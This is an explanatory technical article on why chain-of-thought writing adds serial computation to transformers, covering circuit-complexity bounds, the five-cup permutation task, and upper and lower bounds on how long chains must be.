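# Chain of Thought as Serial Computation in Transformers, and Whether an Answer Settled Early Leaves It Idle

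## How a transformer computes, and what changes when it writes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Users and developers commonly have these models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. This raises accuracy on many problems in mathematics and logic. One explanation is that a transformer can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces each piece of text, so writing more text lets it carry out more of them. In some experiments, however, models settle on their final answer well before the written reasoning ends, which seems to conflict with this explanation. Judging whether it does requires knowing what a transformer does between one written word and the next.

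### Layers, attention and the forward pass

The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. These vectors go through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which each layer has two parts.

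The first part, *attention*, moves information between positions in the text. For each position, the model scores how well it matches itself and every earlier position, but no later ones. It then turns the scores into proportions that sum to one and mixes information from those positions in these proportions. The second part, a small *feed-forward network*, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Each part adds its result to the position's existing vector instead of replacing it.

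After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run of the input through all the layers is a *forward pass*, and it yields one next token. The surrounding program picks either the most probable token or a random draw from the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts another pass on the longer text. A language model writes all its text through this loop. A *chain of thought* is the tokens the loop produces between the question and the final answer, and *direct answering* means answering without one.

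### Up, forward, and down only through a token

Suppose a model has 40 layers and works out something useful at layer 30, at the twelfth token of the text. Attention makes that result available at layer 31, both at the twelfth token and at every later one. It does not make it available at layer 5 of the thirteenth token, because each layer takes its input from the layer directly below. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write this as two channels. If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of layers, then

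$$h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \quad (j \ge i), \qquad\qquad h_i^{L} \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}.$$

The left-hand channel is attention, which runs up through the layers and forward along the text. The right-hand channel runs from the last layer to the written token $x_{i+1}$ and then to the bottom of the stack at the next position, and it is the only route downward. A path that avoids written tokens climbs one layer at each step, so in the 40-layer model it has at most 40 steps, however long the text is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) draws the same picture and describes the chain of thought as working memory that a sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through at some point.

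The downward route is also narrow. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while the vector used to choose it consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Information the token leaves out is available only to layers above the one that computed it.

This can make a model fail at ordinary questions, such as who married the author of *Frankenstein*. The model has to identify Mary Shelley before it can find her husband, and if it identifies her only in a late layer, too few layers may remain to look him up. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on such two-step questions, in which Biran and colleagues took the result from the late layer and inserted it at an earlier one. This corrected up to 66% of the failures. In those cases, the model had the knowledge for both steps but had run out of layers to combine them.

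All of this holds for the standard transformer, but *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes designs for which it fails. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so the paths of computation that bypass its written tokens grow longer as the text does. Some experimental models feed the last layer's vector back into the first layer with no token in between.

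### Work side by side and work in sequence

A forward pass performs an enormous amount of arithmetic, but it can do only a limited number of operations one after another. Take the sum of eight numbers. One person adding them in turn performs seven additions, each of which waits for the one before. Four people can add four pairs at once, two of them can then add the four results in pairs, and one can add the last two numbers. This still takes seven additions, but only three rounds. The *depth* of a computation is the number of rounds it needs, however many operations run side by side in each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as the running time with a separate processor for every operation.

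A longer input gives a transformer more positions to process in parallel, which increases the total work per pass but adds no layers. (Strictly, depth does grow slowly with length, because the sum inside attention over $T$ positions takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds of two-number additions. Doubling the text adds one round per attention layer.) Many tasks split easily into parallel parts, as the sum does, but others seem not to.

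### Five cups

One task of the resistant kind serves as the running example from here on. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A list of $n$ moves follows, each of which rearranges the positions, and the model must say where each cup ends up. Take three moves:

1. Swap the cups in positions 1 and 2.
2. Rotate three cups: the one in position 2 goes to 3, the one in 3 goes to 4, and the one in 4 goes to 2.
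3. Swap the cups in positions 1 and 5.

| After | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Move 1 | B | A | C | D | E |
| Move 2 | B | D | A | C | E |
| Move 3 | E | D | A | C | B |

The order of the moves matters. If the first two were swapped, the row after both would read D A B C E instead of B D A C E, so counting how often each move occurs is not enough. The 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, together with the rule for combining them, form the group $S_5$, and the literature usually calls the task composing permutations in $S_5$.

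A person doing this by hand goes down the list one move at a time, keeping track of the current row of cups. A team can work faster because two moves can be combined into one without knowing where the cups are. Moves 1 and 2 together send whatever is in position 1 to position 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4, and 4 to 2, and leave 5 in place. The team can combine all neighbouring pairs of moves at once, then pair up the results, and so on, so a thousand moves take ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows as $\log_2 n$ for a list of $n$ moves, but the number of layers in a transformer does not grow with the list.

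Tirosh and colleagues trained small transformers, with two layers and two million parameters, on this task. The training lists had 1 to 16 moves drawn from a fixed set of 12, and the training signal included the correct row after every move, which is more help than the final row alone would give. At test time the model had to answer in one parallel pass. After 40,000 training steps, it solved lists of up to six moves but did no better than chance on lists of twelve or more. The researchers then gave a model of the same depth an extra channel from its output at each position to the bottom layer at the next. Trained one position at a time, also for 40,000 steps, this version solved every length up to 16. The channel added only 7% to the parameter count, so it is a more likely explanation for the gap than model size. The first model's failure does not prove that no two-layer transformer could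 handle twelve moves, since training may miss a solution that exists. Showing that none could would take a mathematical proof, and proofs about transformers use terms from the theory of circuits.

Writing gives an ordinary transformer a way to send results from its last layer back to its first. If the model writes the row after each move, each pass only has to find the latest row and the next move, then apply that move to the row. A row is one of 120 possibilities, or about 7 bits, so it fits into one token if the vocabulary has a token for each row. In the terms of Li and colleagues, putting the output back into the input resets its depth to zero. The model needs $n$ passes, one after another.

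### Circuits and complexity classes

A *Boolean circuit* is a network of gates without loops. Its inputs are bits, each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of the bits that reach it, and one gate gives the output. A circuit's *size* is how many gates it has, and its *depth* is how many of them lie on the longest route from any input to the output. Each circuit takes a fixed number of inputs, so a method for lists of any length requires a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$. Theorists ask how size and depth grow with $n$. They usually require polynomial size, meaning the number of gates stays below some fixed power of $n$. Without that condition, depth would mean little, because a circuit could solve any problem in a few layers by encoding a table of all possible inputs and their answers. For 20 moves from the full set of 120, the table would need more than $10^{41}$ entries.

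Five classes of problems come up repeatedly in work on transformers:

| Class | What it contains | Sample problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Problems for circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Add two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, with *majority* gates as well, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Decide whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones (*parity*) |
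| NC1 | Problems for polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows in proportion to $\log n$ | The five cups |
| L | Problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$, enough for a few counters and pointers | In a table where each entry names another, follow the trail from the first entry and decide whether it reaches the last |
| P | Problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in $n$ | Given a circuit and its input bits, work out the output |

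Each class contains the ones above it:

$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{P}.$$

(The comparison with L and P also requires that a simple program can generate the circuit for each input length.) Only the first inclusion is known to be strict, because parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. Most theorists believe the others are strict too, but nobody has proved even that TC0 differs from P.

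Tracking five cups falls on one of these unproved boundaries, the one between TC0 and NC1. As Li and colleagues recount, David Barrington showed in 1986 that the task is *complete* for NC1, which means that a fixed-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a cup-shuffling problem. If fixed-depth circuits with majority gates could track the cups, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. With four cups or fewer, the rearrangements have enough internal structure for TC0 circuits to handle a list of any length.

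Theorists can prove far less than they believe here, and recent results have not closed the gap. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the question whether P equals NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls it the year's most important result in the field so far, and adds that nobody yet knows whether a computer can count the solutions of NP problems in polynomial time. The known bounds for general Boolean circuits are weak. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers noticed a claimed proof in an OpenAI preprint that would show that checking a list for duplicates takes at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some positive $a$, slightly more than linear. Earlier bounds for comparable problems were only linear, and independent specialists have yet to confirm the new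 one. Even if it holds, it will not separate TC0 from NC1, because a shallow circuit can find duplicates by comparing all pairs at once.

Claims that a transformer cannot do something in one pass therefore often assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. They also apply only as inputs grow. A model with a fixed number of layers eventually fails on the cups as the lists of moves get longer, but the theory alone does not establish whether that happens at 10 moves or at 10,000.

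That leaves much open in any particular case. Suppose a model is given a list of cup moves and begins to write out the row of cups after each move, and a test, such as a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, identifies the correct final row before the model has written the first intermediate one. This would be unsurprising for six moves, but for six hundred it would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the model needs the writing to track the cups, unless the test had picked up a lucky guess that the model could not yet rely on. Can a model that already has its answer when it starts writing still need the writing?

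## The limit on a single forward pass

To prove what one forward pass cannot do, theorists translate the pass into a circuit and measure its depth. The result depends on how many bits the model uses for its numbers. A number of unlimited precision could hold the entire input, and the early proofs that transformers can carry out any computation relied on this. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) assumes, more realistically, that for an input of $n$ tokens, the vector at each position holds a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. That is enough bits to store a position in the text (20 bits for a million tokens) but too few to copy the text into one vector.

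### From layers to circuits

The proof begins with a lookup table. A function whose input is $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible inputs. A circuit can therefore use one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 only on that input, and one OR gate for each bit of the answer, which combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit is 1. With the NOT gates at the bottom, the circuit has three levels and a polynomial number of gates. Nearly every operation in a transformer layer, such as scoring a match between two positions or running the feed-forward network, acts on one or two vectors at a time, so three levels are enough to compute it at all positions at once.

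The exception is the sum inside attention, whose depth grows with the text if the circuit adds two numbers at a time. Circuits of majority gates, however, can add $n$ numbers in a fixed number of levels, $d_\oplus$. One layer then needs three levels for the scores, $d_\oplus$ for their total, three for the weighting, $d_\oplus$ for the weighted sum and three for the feed-forward network. With three more levels to set up the input vectors, a transformer with $D$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

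$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,D.$$

The input length $n$ does not appear in this formula. Everything such a transformer can compute in one pass therefore lies in TC0.

The proof limits how fast the circuit grows with input length, but it does not describe an efficient circuit. A real model's vector may contain 4,096 16-bit numbers, and a literal lookup table for it would need $2^{65{,}536}$ rows. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the proof also stops applying once the model reads its own output back.

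### Precision and rounding

Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, however long the text is. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a running total that increases by one each time gets stuck there. Li and colleagues model this by rounding after every addition, and they prove that with a fixed number of bits the bound tightens from TC0 to AC0.

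Rounded addition preserves order, meaning that if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both and the results are rounded. Repeating the same additions can therefore only move a total in one direction until it stops changing. The total cannot keep alternating between two values, as a counter for odd and even must.

This gives a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, because parity has been proved to lie outside AC0. Parity is the same problem as the cup task with two cups, where each move either swaps them or leaves them alone. So for any fixed number of layers and bits, there is a length beyond which no single pass can track even two cups correctly on every list of moves.

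Rounding also complicates the TC0 bound. The original proof assumes that all the numbers are added exactly and the total is rounded once at the end. If the model rounds after each step, the order of the additions matters. In the 16-bit format, for example, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Li and colleagues prove that the TC0 bound still holds with step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers, whose binary point stays in one place. It was not yet known when they wrote whether the bound also holds at logarithmic precision for floating-point numbers, which real models use.

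Most other design choices matter less. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) study transformers that receive extra filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem but provide room for more parallel work. With polynomially many filler tokens, models with fixed precision can solve exactly the problems in AC0, and models with logarithmic precision can solve exactly those in TC0. Once precision is logarithmic, wider vectors, still more precision or a different form of attention do not change the class. TC0 includes multiplying and dividing $n$-bit numbers and adding up $n$ of them, so a single pass can in principle do a good deal of arithmetic.

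### Why five cups are hard

Barrington's theorem places the five cups at the top of NC1 by making cup moves do the work of logic gates. Let a group of moves stand for "false" if it leaves every cup in place, and for "true" if it rotates all five. Take two such rotations of the positions:

$$A: 1\to2\to3\to4\to5\to1, \qquad B: 1\to3\to5\to4\to2\to1.$$

Doing $A$, then $B$, then $A$ backwards, then $B$ backwards sends the cups around $1\to3\to2\to5\to4\to1$, which is again a rotation of all five. If $A$ and its reverse are left out, $B$ and its reverse cancel and no cup moves. The same happens if $B$ and its reverse are left out. The sequence is therefore "true" only if both parts are, which makes it an AND gate.

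A NOT gate is simpler, because adding the reverse rotation after a group of moves turns "true" into no movement and "false" into a rotation. AND and NOT together give every other gate, and renumbering the positions turns any five-cup rotation into the one the next gate requires. Each layer of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $k$ becomes a list of at most $4^k$ moves. Circuits in NC1 have depth $c \log_2 n$ for some constant $c$, so their lists have at most $n^{2c}$ moves, which is polynomial in $n$.

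The trick fails with four cups. Nesting the same forward-and-back pattern produces simpler and simpler rearrangements, and after three rounds the cups always end up where they started. Mathematicians call a group *solvable* if some fixed number of rounds always has this effect.

Unless TC0 equals NC1, then, every fixed stack of layers fails on some lists of five-cup moves once they are long enough. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a stack might still be right on most lists. This is less likely for the cups than for other problems, because random lists of moves are about as hard as any. To randomize a difficult list, one can insert a random rearrangement and its reverse between each pair of neighbouring moves, merge them into the moves on either side, and add a final random rearrangement to undo at the end. Each move now looks random, but the answer to the original list is easy to recover.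 A method that was right on 90% of random lists could therefore solve any list by a majority vote over several randomized versions of it, and the whole procedure takes only fixed depth.

### Other problems and their assumptions

Merrill and Sabharwal apply the same reasoning to other problems. Each is complete for some complexity class, so if a transformer could solve it in one pass, the whole class would be contained in TC0.

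| Problem | One pass fails on long enough inputs if |
|---|---|
| Track five cups | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Decide whether a path joins two points in an undirected graph | TC0 ≠ L |
| Solve linear equations $Ax = b$ with no negative unknowns | TC0 ≠ P |
| Decide whether some assignment makes a logical formula true | TC0 ≠ NP |

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The assumptions become safer further down the table, because each class contains the one above it. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from the rest, but it could differ from the rest and still equal NC1.

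Merrill and Sabharwal list linear equations without the condition on signs, but the problem is complete for P only with that condition. Parallel methods can solve ordinary systems of linear equations in depth that grows roughly as $(\log n)^2$, so showing that a single pass cannot solve them takes a stronger assumption than TC0 ≠ P.

### A limit without unproved assumptions

One way to prove limits on transformers without resolving the open questions of circuit theory is to use the fact that information in a language model flows only forward along the text. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed that a single layer cannot reliably compose two functions (apply one to the output of the other) if the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended unconditional limits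 of this kind to any fixed number of layers.

In their task, the prompt contains $L$ lookup tables $z_1, \dots, z_L$, a starting value $z_0$ and a query $w = (w_1, \dots, w_{L-1})$. The model has to compute

$$i_1 = z_1(z_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell) \quad \text{for } \ell = 1, \dots, L-1,$$

and output $i_L$. The prompt gives the tables in reverse, so the one needed last comes first, and the query stands at the very end. Let the model have $L$ layers with $H$ attention heads each (parallel copies of the attention step), $d$ numbers per head and $p$ bits per number. The theorem states that for a prompt of $n$ tokens and $L$ up to roughly $\log\log n$, no such model solves the task whenever

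$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

The task is hard because the query comes after the tables. A model can merge neighbouring cup moves in advance, but to merge two tables it would need the part of the query that selects a row in the second one, and the positions that hold the tables cannot attend to later text. The final position therefore has to collect the values one after another, and $L$ layers are not enough. With $L+1$ layers the task becomes easy, even for a model whose size grows only as a power of $\log n$. In an *encoder*, a transformer where every position can attend to the whole text, the positions that hold the tables can use the query to merge them in pairs, so about $\log L$ layers are enough.

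Chen and colleagues avoid an obstacle that has stopped others by relying on the one-way flow of information in a decoder. Their proof therefore does not carry over to encoders, for which a comparable limit would be a breakthrough on threshold circuits. The theorem shows that, for this particular arrangement of the prompt, a lack of depth can be hard to make up for with size.

At realistic model sizes, the condition holds only for prompts far longer than any used in practice. A model with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has $Hdp = 65{,}536 = 2^{16}$. With one layer of that size, the prompt would need at least $2^{256}$ tokens to meet the condition, and with two layers it would need at least $2^{4096}$.

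### Shortcuts

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a method a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input, and they look for shortcuts of polynomial width. The tree of merges, which tracks 1,024 cup moves in 10 levels, is one example of a shortcut. In the tree method, the model's vectors represent combined moves instead of rows of cups, so the model can reach the row after move 1,024 without representing the row after move 500.

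Liu and colleagues prove that every process with a fixed, finite set of states has a shortcut of logarithmic depth. Many have a shortcut whose depth does not grow with the input. For example, a single layer can compute parity. Attention averages over the input to obtain the number of ones, and the feed-forward network determines whether that number is odd. Two layers can track a walker who steps left and right between two walls, however far apart the walls are. Fixed-depth shortcuts exist whenever the underlying rearrangements are solvable, as they are for four cups but not for five.

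Training can find shortcuts, but in these experiments the resulting models often lost accuracy on inputs longer than those they had trained on. A shortcut can fail where step-by-step tracking would not. For example, a model that determines parity by counting the ones has to recognise each count as odd or even, and it may never have seen the larger counts in training.

The proof of the logarithmic shortcut used a simplified transformer whose weights changed with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, remove the simplifications. They construct a transformer with one fixed set of weights that handles any length by running a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times. An ordinary transformer built for inputs up to length $n$ can do with fewer layers:

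$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5.$$

This is enough to answer any yes-or-no question about the final row, such as whether cup A is back in position 1. For 1,024 moves, it comes to 45 layers. The rate of four layers per doubling is close to the rate measured in small trained models, about 4.8.

They treat graphs similarly. A path of at most eight steps from one point to another exists if some midpoint lies within four steps of both, so at each level the model can double the path length it has checked. This takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for a graph with $n$ points. It also takes $n^3$ filler tokens, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end, and some attention heads that can attend to the whole text, which ordinary language models lack.

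### What this means for dozens of layers

Solving the two formulas for $n$ gives the largest inputs these constructions can handle at a given number of layers:

| Layers | Cup moves | Points in the graph | Filler tokens for the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 128 | 2 million |
| 45 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 550 billion |
| 80 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion | about $10^{28}$ |

The introduction to Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper gives higher figures for the cups, 107 moves at 32 layers and about 440,000 at 80, because it doesn't round up to whole levels. The graph figures for deeper models have no practical meaning because of the filler tokens they require. The cup figures need no filler. Every four layers double the number of moves, so going from 32 to 80 layers multiplies it by 4,096.

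Extra width is a poor substitute for depth, because a fixed-depth model whose vectors grow only polynomially with the input remains in TC0. Adding depth also has limits. Computing the output of a given circuit is complete for P, and no known method does it in a number of rounds that grows only as some power of $\log n$. Most theorists believe that none exists. A deep model may therefore have to go through a long chain of dependent gates in order, but it does not have to do so for a list of cup moves of the same length.

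The table shows that suitable weights exist, not what any existing model does. Training may not find those weights, and language models have to use the same layers for many other purposes, including processing a move that the prompt spells out in several words. The table also doesn't establish 64 moves as the limit for 32 layers, since a more efficient construction might handle more. Every single pass must eventually fail at some length, but the theory doesn't specify that length. Only experiments can determine whether a single pass works at lengths between that point and those a known construction covers.

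Suppose a test found the correct final row of cups after 600 moves inside a model that had not yet written anything. In a 32-layer model, that would go well beyond the known construction. In an 80-layer model, it would not break any known limit, because 45 layers are enough for a tree of merges over all 600 moves. The 80-layer model could therefore have the answer before writing without having gone through the moves one by one.

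## How written tokens add serial steps, and how many are needed

If a model writes down the row of cups after every move, each pass has to work out at most one move. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit, however deep, if it writes one token for each gate.

### One token per gate

The construction numbers the inputs and gates of a circuit so that every gate comes after the values it depends on. The model writes the value of each gate in that order, as a 0 or a 1, so the token at position 57 is the value of gate 57. The model adds position information to each token before the first layer, and this information encodes the circuit's wiring. At position $i$, it contains the number $i$, the type of gate $i+1$, and the numbers of the two positions that supply that gate's inputs.

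The pass that ends at position $i$ computes gate $i+1$ in three steps. Attention compares the two input numbers with the number stored at each position so far and copies the values from the two positions that match. The feed-forward network then applies the gate. For an AND gate with input bits $a$ and $b$, it can compute $\max(0,\, a+b-1)$, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. Finally, the model writes the result as its next token.

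Li and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that has two inputs, at positions 1 and 2, and two gates. Gate 3 is the NOT of input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the computation runs as follows:

| Position | Token there | Next gate, from the position information | Values fetched | Token written next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None (the next token is an input) | None | None |
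| 2 | 1 | NOT of position 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | AND of positions 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The model has the answer, 1, after two passes. Gate 4 depends on gate 3, and the first pass produces gate 3's value only at the top of the stack. In the second pass, that value is a token at the bottom, like the two inputs. Each gate therefore takes the same small number of layers, however deep the circuit is.

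How much a written step matters can also depend on the question. In this example, if input 2 is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the value of gate 3, so the step is idle and changing its written value would make no difference. If input 2 is 1, changing the same token reverses the answer.

A circuit with $T$ gates takes $T$ tokens. In the notation of Li and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}[T(n),\, \log n,\, 1].$$

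The left side is the class of problems that circuits with about $T(n)$ gates can solve. The right side is the class that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve with about $T(n)$ written tokens, vectors whose length is proportional to $\log n$, and a fixed number of bits per number. The vectors must grow with the input so that the model can distinguish all the positions. With a polynomial number of tokens, such transformers can solve every problem in P. Without a chain, at the same precision, they can solve only problems in AC0.

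The number of tokens matches the size of the circuit, not its depth. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds and 1,023 additions, so a chain with one token per addition would have 1,023 tokens. This is wasteful, because one pass can do much more than one addition. Li and colleagues also show that when the vectors may grow polynomially and the precision logarithmically, $T$ tokens can solve exactly the problems that circuits with about $T+1$ gates can solve. Each "gate" here may solve any problem in TC0, so the chain can leave out every intermediate result that a single pass can compute.

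The construction unrealistically requires a separate model for each input length, because the position information includes the wiring of the circuit for that length. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable model exists for every length, but not that one model can handle all lengths.

### Chain length as running time

Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without one. Later that year, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gave a general account that treats the length of the chain as running time and uses one set of weights for inputs of every length.

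They measure running time on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with a fixed set of internal states. At each step it reads and writes one symbol on each of its tapes and moves by at most one cell. Let $\mathrm{TIME}(t)$ be the problems such a machine solves in about $t$ steps, $\mathrm{SPACE}(s)$ those it solves with about $s$ cells of memory, and $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ those a transformer solves with about $t$ written tokens. Then

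$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{SPACE}(t + \log n), \qquad \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2),$$

where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

The first inclusion holds because a transformer can imitate one step of the machine with each token. Each token records only the new state, the symbols written and the direction of each move, rather than the whole tape. One attention head combines all the moves so far into a position on the tape, and another finds the latest token that wrote to that position, which gives the contents of the current cell. The feed-forward network then determines the next step from the machine's state and the symbols it has read.

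Attention computes averages instead of sums, so the first head gives the position on the tape divided by the number of tokens so far. Cell 6 comes out as 0.6 after ten tokens but 0.3 after twenty, and the two would not match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing each value with one divided by the number of tokens, which gives (0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.05). These pairs point in the same direction, so they become equal when the transformer's existing normalization step rescales them to a standard length.

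Tracking the cups doesn't require a tape, because one token can record the arrangement of the whole row. After $n$ tokens the model has the final arrangement, and one more token answers a yes-or-no question about it. The same method works for any process with a fixed number of states.

The two upper bounds come from simulating the transformer on an ordinary computer. After each token, the computer can discard all the internal vectors and recalculate them for the next one, so it only has to store the written text and a small amount of working data. A chain therefore adds no more memory than its own length. The time bound is quadratic because the computer has to process $n+t$ positions and compare each with at most $n+t$ others.

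The bounds have different consequences for chains of different lengths:

| Chain length | Enough for | Never more than |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $\log n$ | No known problem beyond a single pass | L |
| Proportional to $n$ | The cups, and anything a Turing machine does in linear time | Problems solvable in about $n^2$ steps and with memory proportional to $n$ |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Finding out whether one-way links lead from one point of a graph to another | Problems solvable in about $n^4$ steps and with memory proportional to $n^2$ |
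| Any polynomial in $n$ | Everything in P | P |

The last row is an exact match, but P includes problems that take $n^3$ steps or many more. For an input of 1,000 tokens, $n^3$ is a billion passes through the model. Linear chains may also be too short for some familiar tasks. For example, they cannot handle every kind of nested grammar unless computers can parse all such grammars in roughly quadratic time, and the best known general methods are slower.

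The first inclusion assumes that the transformer's precision grows logarithmically with the length of the text. It also assumes that each attention head divides its attention equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest, whereas a real head gives every position some weight. The model must also be able to normalize a selected part of a vector instead of the whole. For the Turing machine, though not for the cups, each position must attend only to earlier positions and not to itself. The upper bounds need only the assumption about precision.

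### Why very short chains add little

A parallel circuit can avoid generating a short chain one token at a time by checking every possible chain at once. If the chain has $T$ tokens, each of them 0 or 1, the circuit needs a separate section for each of the $2^T$ possible chains. Each section already has all the tokens of its chain, so it can check them simultaneously. For each token, it runs the model on the question and the tokens before it, and tests whether the model would have written that token next. If the model always writes its most probable token, exactly one chain passes every test, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer.

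All this takes only a few more levels than a single pass. It takes many more sections, but if $T = c\log_2 n$, there are only $n^c$ of them, which is polynomial. Li and colleagues conclude that transformers with logarithmic chains remain in AC0 if their precision is fixed, and in TC0 if they use fixed-point numbers with logarithmic precision. This is a tighter limit than the L in the table above, so logarithmic chains cannot track five cups on lists of every length unless TC0 equals NC1. The argument fails for longer chains such as $T = (\log_2 n)^2$, because the number of possible chains is then $n^{\log_2 n}$, which grows faster than any polynomial.

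The argument is about growth with input length, and nobody could use it to replace a real chain, since ten written rows of cups already allow $120^{10}$ combinations, about $6 \times 10^{20}$. A few tokens can still help an existing model a great deal, because each one gives it another run through all its layers. If a model identifies the author of *Frankenstein* in too late a layer to look up her husband, writing "Mary Shelley" makes every layer available for the lookup.

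Extra layers and written tokens both add sequential steps, but layers carry far more information from one step to the next. If the number of layers grows as $\log n$, a transformer can track the cups by merging moves in pairs. Each layer receives a full vector from every position, so hundreds of merged moves can pass to it at once. A chain of $\log n$ tokens would allow a similar number of sequential steps, but each token returns only one symbol to the bottom of the stack, and the merged moves stay at the layers where the model computed them.

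*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) finds a similar trade-off for questions with a branching structure, such as evaluating a nested logical formula. A transformer can answer questions of size $n$ if its number of layers grows logarithmically with $n$, or if it has a fixed number of layers and writes a chain of $n$ tokens. Under standard assumptions, no transformer can answer all such questions if both its number of layers and the length of its chain stay fixed.

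### How short a chain can be

One row per move is enough to track the cups, but the chain can be shorter. The result on chains of TC0 gates implies that about $n/\log n$ tokens suffice if the vectors may grow polynomially. The model can group the moves into blocks of $\log_2 n$, look up each block's combined effect in a table, and write one row per block. The table needs $120^{\log_2 n} \approx n^{6.9}$ entries, which is polynomial in $n$.

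Merging moves in pairs is more practical than a table of this size. In the construction from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, 32 layers are enough for 64 moves. A 32-layer model could in principle combine the last row it wrote with the next 63 moves and write the resulting row, getting through 600 moves with ten written rows. A model that writes all 600 rows may therefore write far more than it needs, even if it needs some of them.

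Proving that a chain must have a certain length is harder. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* for a simplified model in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. For their main example, parity (the cup task with two cups), they prove that the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits, $N$. The obvious chain, which writes after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, is therefore as short as possible up to a constant factor.

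The proof starts from a chain that is supposed to grow more slowly than $N$, and shows that such a chain would overlook most of the input:

1. Fix some of the input bits so that they attract the attention heads. Amiri and colleagues show that one can do this so that every internal vector depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, while most of the input is still free to vary.
2. Go through the chain token by token, and fix the further input bits on which each token depends. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, this takes at most $c \cdot H \cdot L$ bits per token.
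3. If the chain grows more slowly than $N$, all these bits together eventually make up only a small part of the input. Every token in the chain is now fixed, including the answer, although most of the input bits are not.

This is impossible for parity, since changing any one free bit changes the correct answer. The argument does not apply to tasks like checking whether all the bits are 1, because a single 0 determines the answer. One attention head can find that 0 without a chain of thought.

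The same method gives linear lower bounds for three other tasks: the middle digit of a product, the median of a list, and paths through a graph. Long multiplication of two $N$-digit numbers takes about $N^2$ tokens, which is many more than necessary, since Amiri and colleagues construct a chain of about $N \log N$.

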